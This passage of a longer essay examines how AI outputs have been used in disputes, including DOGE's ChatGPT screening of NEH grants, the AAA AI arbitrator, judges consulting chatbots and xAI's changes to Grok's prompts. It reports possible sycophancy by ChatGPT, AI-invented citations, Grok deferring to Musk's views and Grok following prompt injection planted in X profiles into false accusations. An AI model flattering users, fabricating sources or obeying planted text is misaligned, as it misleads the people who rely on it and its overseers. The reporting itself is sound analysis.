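In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had already awarded. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, reconstructs how this happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. She is the federal judge in New York who decided the lawsuits brought by scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant-holders.

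President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant made under President Biden by how strongly it related to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", and marked 1,162 grants as not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office set up in 2025 to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before.

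Fox gave ChatGPT the description of each of the 1,162 grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with a brief factual explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI or check what ChatGPT understood by it. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), neither the staff nor ChatGPT flagged about 400 of the grants. This implies that ChatGPT answered yes for roughly 760 of the 1,162, or nearly two-thirds of the grants that the agency's staff had cleared.

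Some of the answers are hard to defend. ChatGPT linked DEI to the restoration of Albany's oldest Dutch colonial house because the project celebrated the architecture and culture of that period. It gave the same label to an edition of ancient Roman laws and a project to digitise recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Other answers had a clearer connection to DEI, such as those on a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans in 1873.

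McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That would be sycophancy, but nobody tested it, and the wording of the question offers a simpler explanation. Almost any project about history or culture relates to diversity in some way, so the words "at all" make a positive answer very likely. A neutral question with a definition of DEI might have produced far fewer positive answers.

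### What grant-holders and the agency's chairman learned

The grant-holders were not told about ChatGPT. They received notices stating that their grants no longer fitted the agency's needs and priorities and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. One version of the notice does not mention DEI either. Fox sent the notices from an address outside the agency, and DOGE staff typed the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, as the signature. A scholar whose project ChatGPT had misread could not have known to object to the misreading.

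Fox and Cavanaugh presented the verdicts to McDonald instead, in a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale". For the grants ChatGPT had flagged, the column contained its explanations word for word. McDonald did not know where they came from. On 1 April he tried to use them to save grants, writing that funding should continue wherever the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but he acknowledged in the same email that the decision was Fox and Cavanaugh's. They rejected his proposal. When lawyers later showed him some of the explanations, he said several made no sense.

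McDonald's attempt shows that even a poor explanation can help someone challenge a verdict if the decision-maker is willing to listen. But Fox and Cavanaugh used ChatGPT's answers only against grants. They presumed that the roughly 400 grants without a DEI label were wasteful unless they matched the administration's priorities. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. Cavanaugh testified that no DEI-related grant could go on the list of grants to keep, so a "yes" from ChatGPT ruled a grant out, and a "no" seems to have left it with about a one-in-ten chance of survival.

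For most grants, therefore, ChatGPT probably changed the recorded reason for cancellation rather than the outcome. This is an extreme case of selective adherence. McMahon found that 1,057 grants, including those flagged by NEH staff, lost their funding solely because of the DEI label. Both can be true, because officials acted on that label but might have cancelled most of those grants for some other reason without it.

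### "The devil made me do it"

The official record of the decision that the government first gave the court contained 27 documents and did not mention ChatGPT. McMahon ordered the government to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more, including the first documents the court had showing how DOGE chose the grants. The government then withheld 96 documents as privileged, and the court ordered it to release those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

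Once ChatGPT's role was known, the government played it down. Fox testified that the answers were only an "intermediary step", and the government quoted him as having used ChatGPT to "inform" the rationale. But the government also argued that if the process had classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had done so, not the government. It is hard to reconcile describing ChatGPT as a minor aid to human judgment with holding it responsible for the judgment that mattered most.

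McMahon rejected the attempt to shift responsibility, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen ChatGPT, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a case in which Fox had disagreed with a DEI rationale and spared the grant. Fox had also defended some of the labels under oath, which makes it hard to claim that the judgments were ChatGPT's and not his. For example, he agreed that the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because it focused on one race.

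On 7 May 2026 she ruled the cancellations unlawful for three reasons. They punished grant-holders for their perceived views and their association with the Biden administration, they classified grants by characteristics such as race, religion and sex, and DOGE had no legal authority to make them. None of these reasons depends on ChatGPT's accuracy, and she wrote that it did not matter whether a DEI label was correct, because officials could not lawfully cancel a grant on that basis. Cancellations based on a list compiled by hand would have been unlawful for the same reasons, so the ruling does not settle when an agency may use a language model to sort cases.

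The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from using them as grounds to redirect the money. It did not order immediate payment, which might require a separate claim in another court. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. On 5 August the court ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be held back in case the plaintiffs' lawyers later win fees from it, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports.

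### Decisive to the person, advisory in court

An organisation avoids scrutiny twice if it treats a system's output as final when dealing with a customer, then calls it advice when a judge asks. The customer cannot argue with the system, and the organisation tells the judge that the system did not make the decision. The three cases fit this description to different degrees.

| Case | What affected people faced | How the organisation described the system in the dispute | What courts have found |
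|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | A debt or prosecution based on Horizon's figure | Robust and very unlikely to have caused the losses | Horizon was unreliable for much of its life |
| nH Predict | A notice ending cover, allegedly based on the estimate | A guide that does not decide cover | No ruling yet on who or what decided |
| Humanities grants | A cancellation notice that did not mention ChatGPT | An intermediary step, but also the source of any unlawful classification | The government was responsible for its use of ChatGPT |

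If the plaintiffs prove their allegations, the nH Predict case would be the best example of this pattern. So far only half of the pattern is established. UnitedHealth calls the program a guide, but no court has found that the company treated its estimates as binding. The company's position may also have been consistent, since telling a patient that cover will end on a certain date does not amount to saying that a program chose the date.

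The grants case fits in a different way, because the change was between how officials used ChatGPT's answers and how they later described them, not between two things they told the grant-holders. Grant-holders who did not know about ChatGPT could not have seen it as decisive. Within the process, however, a "yes" ruled out any chance of keeping the grant, and officials described it as an intermediary step only in court.

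Horizon does not fit this pattern, because the Post Office insisted that the software's figures were accurate in letters to subpostmasters, in criminal trials and in the High Court. It came closest to distancing itself from the software when it treated the accounts as the subpostmaster's own, as in Castleton's case. But this made Horizon's figure more binding, because the subpostmaster then had to disprove a statement he had supposedly made himself.

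The difference probably comes from what each organisation needed to prove. The Post Office was claiming money and prosecuting people, often with little evidence except Horizon's figures, so it would have lost many cases by admitting that the figures were only a rough guide. UnitedHealth and the government were accused of letting a system make decisions, or of using it to make unlawful ones, so they gained by making its role seem smaller. If this is right, an insurer that calls its software a guide when patients sue over a refusal would defend the same software as accurate when trying to recover an overpayment. Three cases are too few to establish this, particularly as they became well known because people suffered serious losses and went to court.

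An organisation's description of its system is weak evidence of how staff used it. Better evidence would be how often they departed from the output and what else they looked at before deciding. This is why Fox's failure to name one grant he had spared was revealing. The documents that UnitedHealth has to disclose may provide similar evidence about nH Predict. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate whether Horizon was reliable before prosecuting people on the basis of its data.

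In all three cases, the organisation had information that the other side needed, and people got much of it only through litigation. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and the Post Office at first disputed that it was relevant to the subpostmasters' claims. The government left ChatGPT out of its official record, and UnitedHealth opposed the disclosure that the court later ordered. Castleton had no lawyer and no access to the log, and the court could presume that the computer was working properly unless he produced evidence that it was not. That presumption helped the Post Office win cases that it might have lost if the other side had seen what Fujitsu knew.

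Getting the information can also take too long. The grant-holders waited 13 months for the trial court's final ruling, and that ruling is now under appeal. Subpostmasters waited until about 20 years after Horizon was introduced for a court to find it unreliable. Lokken died before his family's case began, and three years later no court has decided whether a clinician or a program ended his cover.

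## Disputes submitted to a machine by rule or agreement

People sometimes agree on a procedure for having a machine settle their dispute before they know its answer. Neither side can then reword the question in its own favour or ask again after an unwelcome reply. The loser is bound by the answer even if it is mistaken. The answer may also be better evidence than a screenshot from one side, since neither side picked it from several replies.

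### Line calls in tennis

At most large professional tennis tournaments, a computer system decides whether a ball landed in or out. The best-known system, Hawk-Eye, films the ball with cameras around the court, and its software combines the views into a three-dimensional path to calculate where the ball touched the ground. From 2006, players could use Hawk-Eye to challenge a line judge's call. At many events it now makes the calls itself, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025.

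The question is the same for every ball, and players accept the system by entering the tournament. Its call stands even when a player can point to evidence against it. At the 2025 Madrid Open, Alexander Zverev thought a mark in the clay showed that his opponent's shot had landed out, although the system had called it in. The umpire was not allowed to overrule the system based on a mark, and gave Zverev a warning for photographing the mark with his phone.

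The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2008), in *You Cannot Be Serious!*, criticised the way Hawk-Eye presents its results. Viewers see an animation in which the ball leaves a sharp mark on one side of the line. But the cameras capture only separate moments, so the software estimates the ball's path between them, and the manufacturer put the average error at 3.6 millimetres. In the 2007 Wimbledon final, Hawk-Eye reversed a call against Rafael Nadal when it showed his shot catching the line by about one millimetre, and his opponent, Roger Federer, asked the umpire to switch the system off.

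If Hawk-Eye's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an average error of 3.6 mm means a standard deviation of 3.6 × √(π/2), or about 4.5 mm. A ball shown in by 1 mm then has roughly a 41% chance of having been out, if nothing else is known about where it landed. The chance falls to about 13% at 5 mm and 1% at 10 mm. Later versions are more accurate, but the closest calls are still uncertain. Collins and Evans wanted the display to show this uncertainty.

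A call with a 41% chance of being wrong can still be a good ruling, even though it is poor evidence of where the ball landed. The players need an answer before the next point, and errors that average out to zero favour neither of them in the long run. Collins and Evans's criticism applies most strongly to the animation, which makes a ruling look like a perfect measurement. Tournaments could show the margin of error and keep the call final.

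The procedure can also fail. At Wimbledon in July 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off part of the line-calling system during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game when Kartal hit a ball clearly out, and no call came. The rules required the umpire to make the call or, if he could not, to have the point replayed. He ordered a replay, and Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, though she won the match. The organisers apologised and stopped operators from switching off ball tracking by hand.

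### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute privately, and courts normally enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association, a leading provider, now offers a version in which an AI system drafts the award. The service opened for construction disputes on 3 November 2025, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), and has since added other commercial disputes. All cases must have two parties and rely on documents alone, without live witnesses.

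The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* set out the procedure:

1. *Consent.* The claimant files a short description of the dispute, the amount claimed and any existing arbitration agreement, and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the AI procedure. If it refuses, the association refunds the money, and a contract that requires arbitration with the association sends the case to a traditional arbitrator.
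2. *Submissions.* The claimant has ten business days to send arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The respondent then has ten to answer, and the claimant ten more to reply. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what these submissions contain.
3. *Summaries.* The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and law, and prepares a timeline and an outline of the main issues. Both parties can check the summaries and comment on them.
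4. *Choice of arbitrator.* The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. The arbitrator must disclose any possible conflict of interest, and the association replaces an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias.
5. *Draft award.* The AI analyses the key issues and the arbitrator gives feedback. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons, which may include damages and legal fees.
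6. *Final award.* The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. For ten business days either party can ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider who won.

This procedure avoids several weaknesses of a chatbot screenshot. Both sides supply facts, neither controls the instructions given to the AI, and the loser cannot discard the result. The parties may instead choose at the start to have a non-binding award, in which case they agree not to cite it as evidence in any other arbitration or lawsuit.

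Parties can still test their arguments before filing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) describes a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of reasoning to predict an outcome from one party's submission. A company could try several versions of its argument and file the most successful one, although it could not know what its opponent would file. It could also show the opponent a favourable simulation during settlement talks, but that prediction would again be based on only one side's submission.

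It is hard to establish how much the human arbitrator decides. On its web page, the association promises "100% Human Judgment" and denies that the AI makes case decisions. Under the rules, however, the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the human reviews and finalises. Those descriptions are compatible if arbitrators examine the evidence themselves and change drafts whenever they disagree. If they mostly check that a draft reads well, the AI's preliminary decision is in practice final. Research on automation bias gives some reason to worry about this.

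The parties have little means of finding out, because they do not see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the key issues, and they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in any related court case. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the AI's errors, but its rules also protect the arbitrator from legal liability. Arbitrators in ordinary cases have similar protection, but they do not normally start from a machine's decision. The association could publish how often arbitrators reverse the AI's draft, without identifying any case.

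As of March 2026, the service had not issued its first award, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, Quinn Emanuel reported. The association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It quoted almost the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing". Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported a larger reduction in time, from 60–75 days to 30–45. The standard deadlines in the rules add up to about nine weeks for a case without a counterclaim, plus the time for commenting on summaries. Each party may also ask for five more business days in each submission period. None of these figures measures whether the awards are right, or whether a human working alone would have reached the same ones.

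### An arbitrator accused of using ChatGPT

In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer challenged an arbitration award partly on the ground that the arbitrator had used AI without the parties' agreement. Valve runs Steam, an online store for computer games. The arbitrator decided in its favour in January 2025, after a ten-day hearing that covered LaPaglia's claims and those of 22 other people. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers by combining the claims without consent and by handing his decision to an AI. The contract provided for "a neutral arbitrator", which LaPaglia took to mean a human one.

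Some of his evidence was circumstantial. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* explains that the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. According to the petition, the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. These facts are consistent with AI use, but also with a busy arbitrator working quickly.

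Other evidence came from the award's text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) quotes the petition's complaint that the award contained facts nobody had presented, such as a remark about horror elements on the gaming platform Roblox. The petition called the remark untrue because Roblox is a children's game with no horror in it, but Roblox hosts popular horror games made by its users, so the arbitrator may have been right. The better objection is that he should not have relied on facts outside the record, since the parties had no chance to answer them, though a human arbitrator can make that mistake without using AI.

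LaPaglia also cited a chatbot. A law clerk working for his lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the paragraph about Roblox, and it answered AI, for reasons such as awkward phrasing and redundancy. People also write awkward and redundant paragraphs, and the petition gave the court little reason to think that ChatGPT could tell the difference. Unlike the award, ChatGPT's answer was to a question that only one side had chosen.

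Valve replied that this was LaPaglia's only purported evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. It added that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for a brief containing citations an AI had made up, and that the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it. The last two points damage the credibility of LaPaglia's side, but they aren't evidence of how the arbitrator wrote the award.

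Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case on 9 December 2025 because it did not involve more than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear this kind of dispute. She did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have invalidated his award.

A Canadian court did reach that question. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which an AI had invented every legal citation in an arbitrator's award. On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award, holding that arbitrators may use AI for assistance but may not let it drive the decision. The award itself provided clearer proof than there was in LaPaglia, because anyone could look for the cited cases and find that they did not exist.

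The same facts might not be enough to cancel an award in the United States. The Federal Arbitration Act lets courts do so only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, and courts generally cannot examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough. An American who objects to an arbitrator's secret use of AI therefore has a better chance arguing that the arbitrator delegated work the contract assigned to him than arguing that the award is wrong.

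Amy Schmitz, another law professor, questioned whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved, even if the parties had agreed to that arrangement and the Act generally requires courts to respect such agreements. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill that would prohibit arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks federal law might override an outright state ban.

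### Judges who ask chatbots what words mean

A few American judges have consulted a chatbot to find the ordinary meaning of a word, which often determines how a court reads a contract or a law. The judge words the question and has no stake in who wins. The parties are bound by the judge's decision, but they have not agreed to the use of a chatbot and usually learn of it only when they read the opinion.

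The best-known example is Judge Kevin Newsom's concurrence (a separate opinion agreeing with the outcome) in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). James Snell, a landscaper, had installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's garden, and a girl was hurt on it. His insurance covered landscaping, but the insurer refused to defend him in the resulting lawsuit. After finding dictionaries unsatisfying, Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether it includes installing an in-ground trampoline. Both ChatGPT and Google's Bard answered yes.

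Snell still lost because he had denied on his insurance application doing any work on recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application was part of the policy. The court therefore did not need to define landscaping, and the chatbots' answers did not affect anyone's rights.

Newsom proposed language models as one aid among several. He argued that developers train them on huge amounts of everyday writing, that they take account of context, and that anyone can use them cheaply. He also listed objections: models make things up, they learn little from unwritten speech, and lawyers or judges might try different questions until they got the answer they wanted.

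Newsom returned to the idea later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. The question was whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him, which would lengthen the robber's sentence. Newsom asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The 30 replies differed in wording and detail but had a common core. He thought some variation was a good sign, because people asked to define a phrase would not all use the same words either. The court upheld the longer sentence because its earlier decisions required it.

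Repeating one question 30 times measures how much chance affects the answers, but not how much the wording does. An insurer in a case like Snell's might have preferred to ask whether most people would call a trampoline installer a landscaper. That sounds like the same issue, but it draws attention to the worker's trade instead of the work, and a model could easily answer no.

Jonathan Choi (2025) tested this sensitivity in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He gave language models many rephrasings of the same interpretive questions and found that their judgments depended heavily on the wording, the model and the method he used to convert its output into an answer. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Purushothama, Min and colleagues, similarly reports that changing the format of a question about insurance coverage could lead a model to a very different conclusion.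 The models' answers also matched those of ordinary people only weakly to moderately, which is a poor result if ordinary meaning is what ordinary people understand.

Newer models may do better, but a judge cannot assume so without comparing them with people on similar questions. Judges could reduce the problem by letting both parties propose wordings before anyone queries the models, then reporting all the answers. If two fair wordings produce different verdicts, the models' answers do not settle the matter.

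In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned the animal cruelty conviction of an owner who had left a dog in a hot car, because the prosecution had not presented enough evidence. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, thought the danger was common knowledge and cited an answer from ChatGPT that supported his view. Asking a chatbot what is common knowledge is risky in a criminal case because the answer can take the place of evidence that the prosecution was supposed to provide, and the defendant cannot cross-examine anyone about it.

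### An expert witness who asked for one answer

An expert witness's opinion is evidence from one side, even if the expert is meant to be neutral. A 2026 trial in Houston showed how an AI can help an expert write the opinion a client wants. In 2020, a gas explosion at Watson Grinding's factory killed three people and damaged nearby homes. Residents sued the manufacturer 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, to write a $90,000 report on the explosion.

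According to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*, the residents' lawyers became suspicious when they saw a document called a "Citation Overlay", which they recognised as AI-generated. They asked for the expert witness's prompts. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), his deposition (questioning under oath before trial) stopped for three hours while he collected them, and he produced 350 pages of ChatGPT conversations. He had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

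The most damaging prompt appears in court documents obtained by 404 Media for *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for an exceptional report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". Given that instruction, ChatGPT would probably have argued for 3M's innocence whatever the facts were, so its conclusion was worth almost nothing as evidence. Particular statements in the report could still have been true, but someone would have had to check each one.

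The residents' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). 3M tried to have its own expert disqualified. The residents then called him to testify, and he admitted that most of the report came from ChatGPT but defended his qualifications. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million in damages. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

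The prompts may not be why 3M lost the case. The explosion led to several trials, and in May another Houston jury cleared 3M of responsibility in a lawsuit by business and property owners (Martínez 2026, *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*). The two juries may have heard different evidence on many points, so we cannot tell from the results how much Autenrieth's testimony mattered.

Using ChatGPT does not automatically disqualify an expert witness. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a lawsuit over an axe whose head had come loose. The injured man's expert said that the maker should have secured the head with a pin. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT about the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle, and the court let him testify. He had already formed his opinion, so it did not come from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's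 agreement adds little, though, because an expert might never mention a private question if the answer was unwelcome.

An AI that writes none of an expert's report can still influence it by selecting the documents the expert reads. If the prompt leaves out inconvenient documents, even an honest expert can reach the wrong conclusion. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) discusses an expert whose team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. A federal judge held that those prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete record.

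The residents in Houston eventually saw more of the AI's work than parties to an AI-led arbitration are allowed to. They also had more need to see it, because 3M's expert had written the prompts to help 3M win. Both parties to the arbitration have at least accepted the system and had the chance to correct its summaries. But if the AI misunderstands the law in its draft and the human arbitrator misses the error, the loser will see only the finished award.

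### Statements both sides can endorse

An AI can also help people in a dispute without deciding who is right. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, usually in small groups, discussed political questions such as whether to lower the voting age.

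Each member of a group wrote an opinion in private. A language model used all the opinions to draft several group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member had written, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a winner. The members then wrote criticisms of the winning statement. The system used the criticisms to draft new statements and chose among them in the same way.

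The voting rule matters because "common ground" could otherwise mean only the majority's opinion. The researchers used the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. If most members prefer one draft to each of the others, that draft wins, so three people in a group of five could choose a statement that the other two dislike. In practice, the winning statements respected the majority's position but also included dissenting views, and the round of criticism gave the minority another chance to change the text.

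Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The effects are modest, and people who volunteer to discuss public policy with strangers may be easier to bring together than two people who are already angry with each other. In a dispute between two people, the vote is also tied if each prefers a different draft.

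Every member contributes an opinion and the system responds to the whole group, so nobody can get a favourable result by asking first or leaving out the other side's account. Someone could still exaggerate an opinion to move the statement closer to their own view. The system also does not check facts, so a group can agree on a statement that is false.

That limits its use in a quarrel like the one between Nadia and Omar over the cancelled holiday. It might draft a statement saying that they should have written down who would pay, and that neither meant to cheat the other. Both could sign it and perhaps stay friends. They would still have to decide who pays, and if that depends on whether Omar made a promise, someone has to check the messages.

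## When the system's operator shapes and explains its verdicts

In an AI-led arbitration, the system's operator, rather than either party, writes its instructions. The operator of a public chatbot has the same power, and may also have a stake in the disputes people bring to the chatbot. Grok is the best-documented case. Its owner, Elon Musk, argues about politics on the same network where users ask Grok to settle political arguments.

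An operator can affect a verdict, or what people make of it, at five points:

- *Training.* The operator chooses the material and the scoring that shape the model. Outsiders rarely see these choices.
- *System prompt.* The operator can edit the standing instructions in minutes, which may change every later reply. Some operators publish them.
- *Sources.* The operator decides what the chatbot can search, and can tell it which sources to distrust.
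- *Corrections.* The operator can delete a published reply, or adjust the system until the same question gets a different answer.
- *Explanation.* After a reply causes an outcry, the operator tells the public why the system produced it, usually from records that nobody else can check.

### Instructions about Musk, Trump and South Africa

In February 2025, X users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the instruction without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it out. He argued that the system was "working as it should" because xAI left the prompt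 open to users, who found the instruction by reading it.

Openness did help here, but one employee had been able to change what Grok said about its owner, and it took users to expose the change. Removing the instruction may not have restored the old answers for long. That month Grok told Fortune that Musk "amplifies disinformation". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that by April Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also influencing Grok in some other way, such as further training. A routine update might have had the same effect unintentionally. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more transparency about such controls.

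On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary got a discussion of violence against white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not name the person who made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it also did not say what happened to the staff involved. Somebody deleted many of the replies, which made it harder for outsiders to study what had happened.

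A day later Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that xAI attributed this to the same change. That is plausible if the change told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general, since a model could apply such an instruction to subjects its author hadn't considered. The Holocaust replies would then be both a mistake and the result of an instruction.

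xAI promised to review prompt changes, monitor Grok around the clock and publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. xAI still lists a public collection of prompts there for both the Grok assistant and the bot on X.

### The July 2025 prompt changes

Published prompts let outsiders follow the next change closely. xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, Czopek (2025) reported for PolitiFact. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok was now to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect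 claims on 8 July.

Musk, xAI and Grok gave different explanations. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and later blamed a "system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. xAI's apology blamed an outdated instruction that made Grok copy the tone of posts on X and said the underlying model was not at fault, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* quotes an antisemitic post in which Grok credited "Elon's recent tweaks".

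Musk's and xAI's accounts can both be true, because an instruction to copy the tone of posts would make Grok easy to provoke. But Musk's account blames users for manipulating Grok, while xAI's blames the company for leaving in an old instruction. Grok's remark is the weakest evidence, because a chatbot asked about its own behaviour may repeat its real instructions or make up a plausible story from what people are already saying online.

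xAI's apology also revealed a gap in its published prompts. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that it blamed a line telling Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reports that this line appears nowhere in the history of prompts xAI had published. Anyone who had relied on that history would have wrongly concluded that Grok had no such instruction. xAI was copying the prompts across by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever they changed.

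### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

An operator can influence a system's answers without giving it an explicit instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 often searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion, immigration and the war in Gaza. Nothing in its system prompt required this. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Simon Willison thought the most likely explanation was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and so used his views to guide its answers.

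Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked "who do you" support in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but compared arguments from a range of sources when asked "who should one" support. The results also varied between users. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* says that Willison and two others saw Grok search for Musk's posts, and that it answered "Israel" in Willison's test. Another user saw Grok search for its own previously reported opinions and answer "Palestine".

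xAI gave much the same explanation as Willison. It said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", promised to fix the model and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". Nobody outside xAI can confirm the explanation, but it fits the effect of the wording, since a question about what "you" think invites the model to work out who it is supposed to be. If it is right, someone who cited Grok in support of Musk was partly citing Musk, and the published prompt gave no hint of it.

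### Grok's explanation of its August 2026 replies

In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of a serious crime and called for his assassination. Grok was repeating inflammatory text that users had put in their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Prompt injection means planting text in material that a model will read, so that the model treats it as an instruction or as fact.

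Grok itself called this a "prompt-injection glitch". The explanation is credible because other people could read the planted text in the profiles, and Grok's statement adds almost no support. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* reports that Musk had also blamed users when Grok praised him extravagantly, saying that "adversarial prompting" had caused it. An operator can give this explanation for almost any embarrassing reply, so it needs evidence such as the planted text each time.

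Later that month some users of Grok's website received paragraphs of gibberish. The Grok account on X called it a rare temporary fault and advised people to start a new chat, while xAI did not respond to TechCrunch's request for comment, according to *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026). This is convenient for an operator, because the public gets an explanation that the operator can call the chatbot's mistake if it proves wrong.

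### Forty-one questions under successive prompts

The New York Times measured how far xAI's prompt changes had moved Grok's answers. Through Grok's API, its reporters asked the bot 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using xAI's system prompts from different times. This partly recreated earlier versions of the bot.

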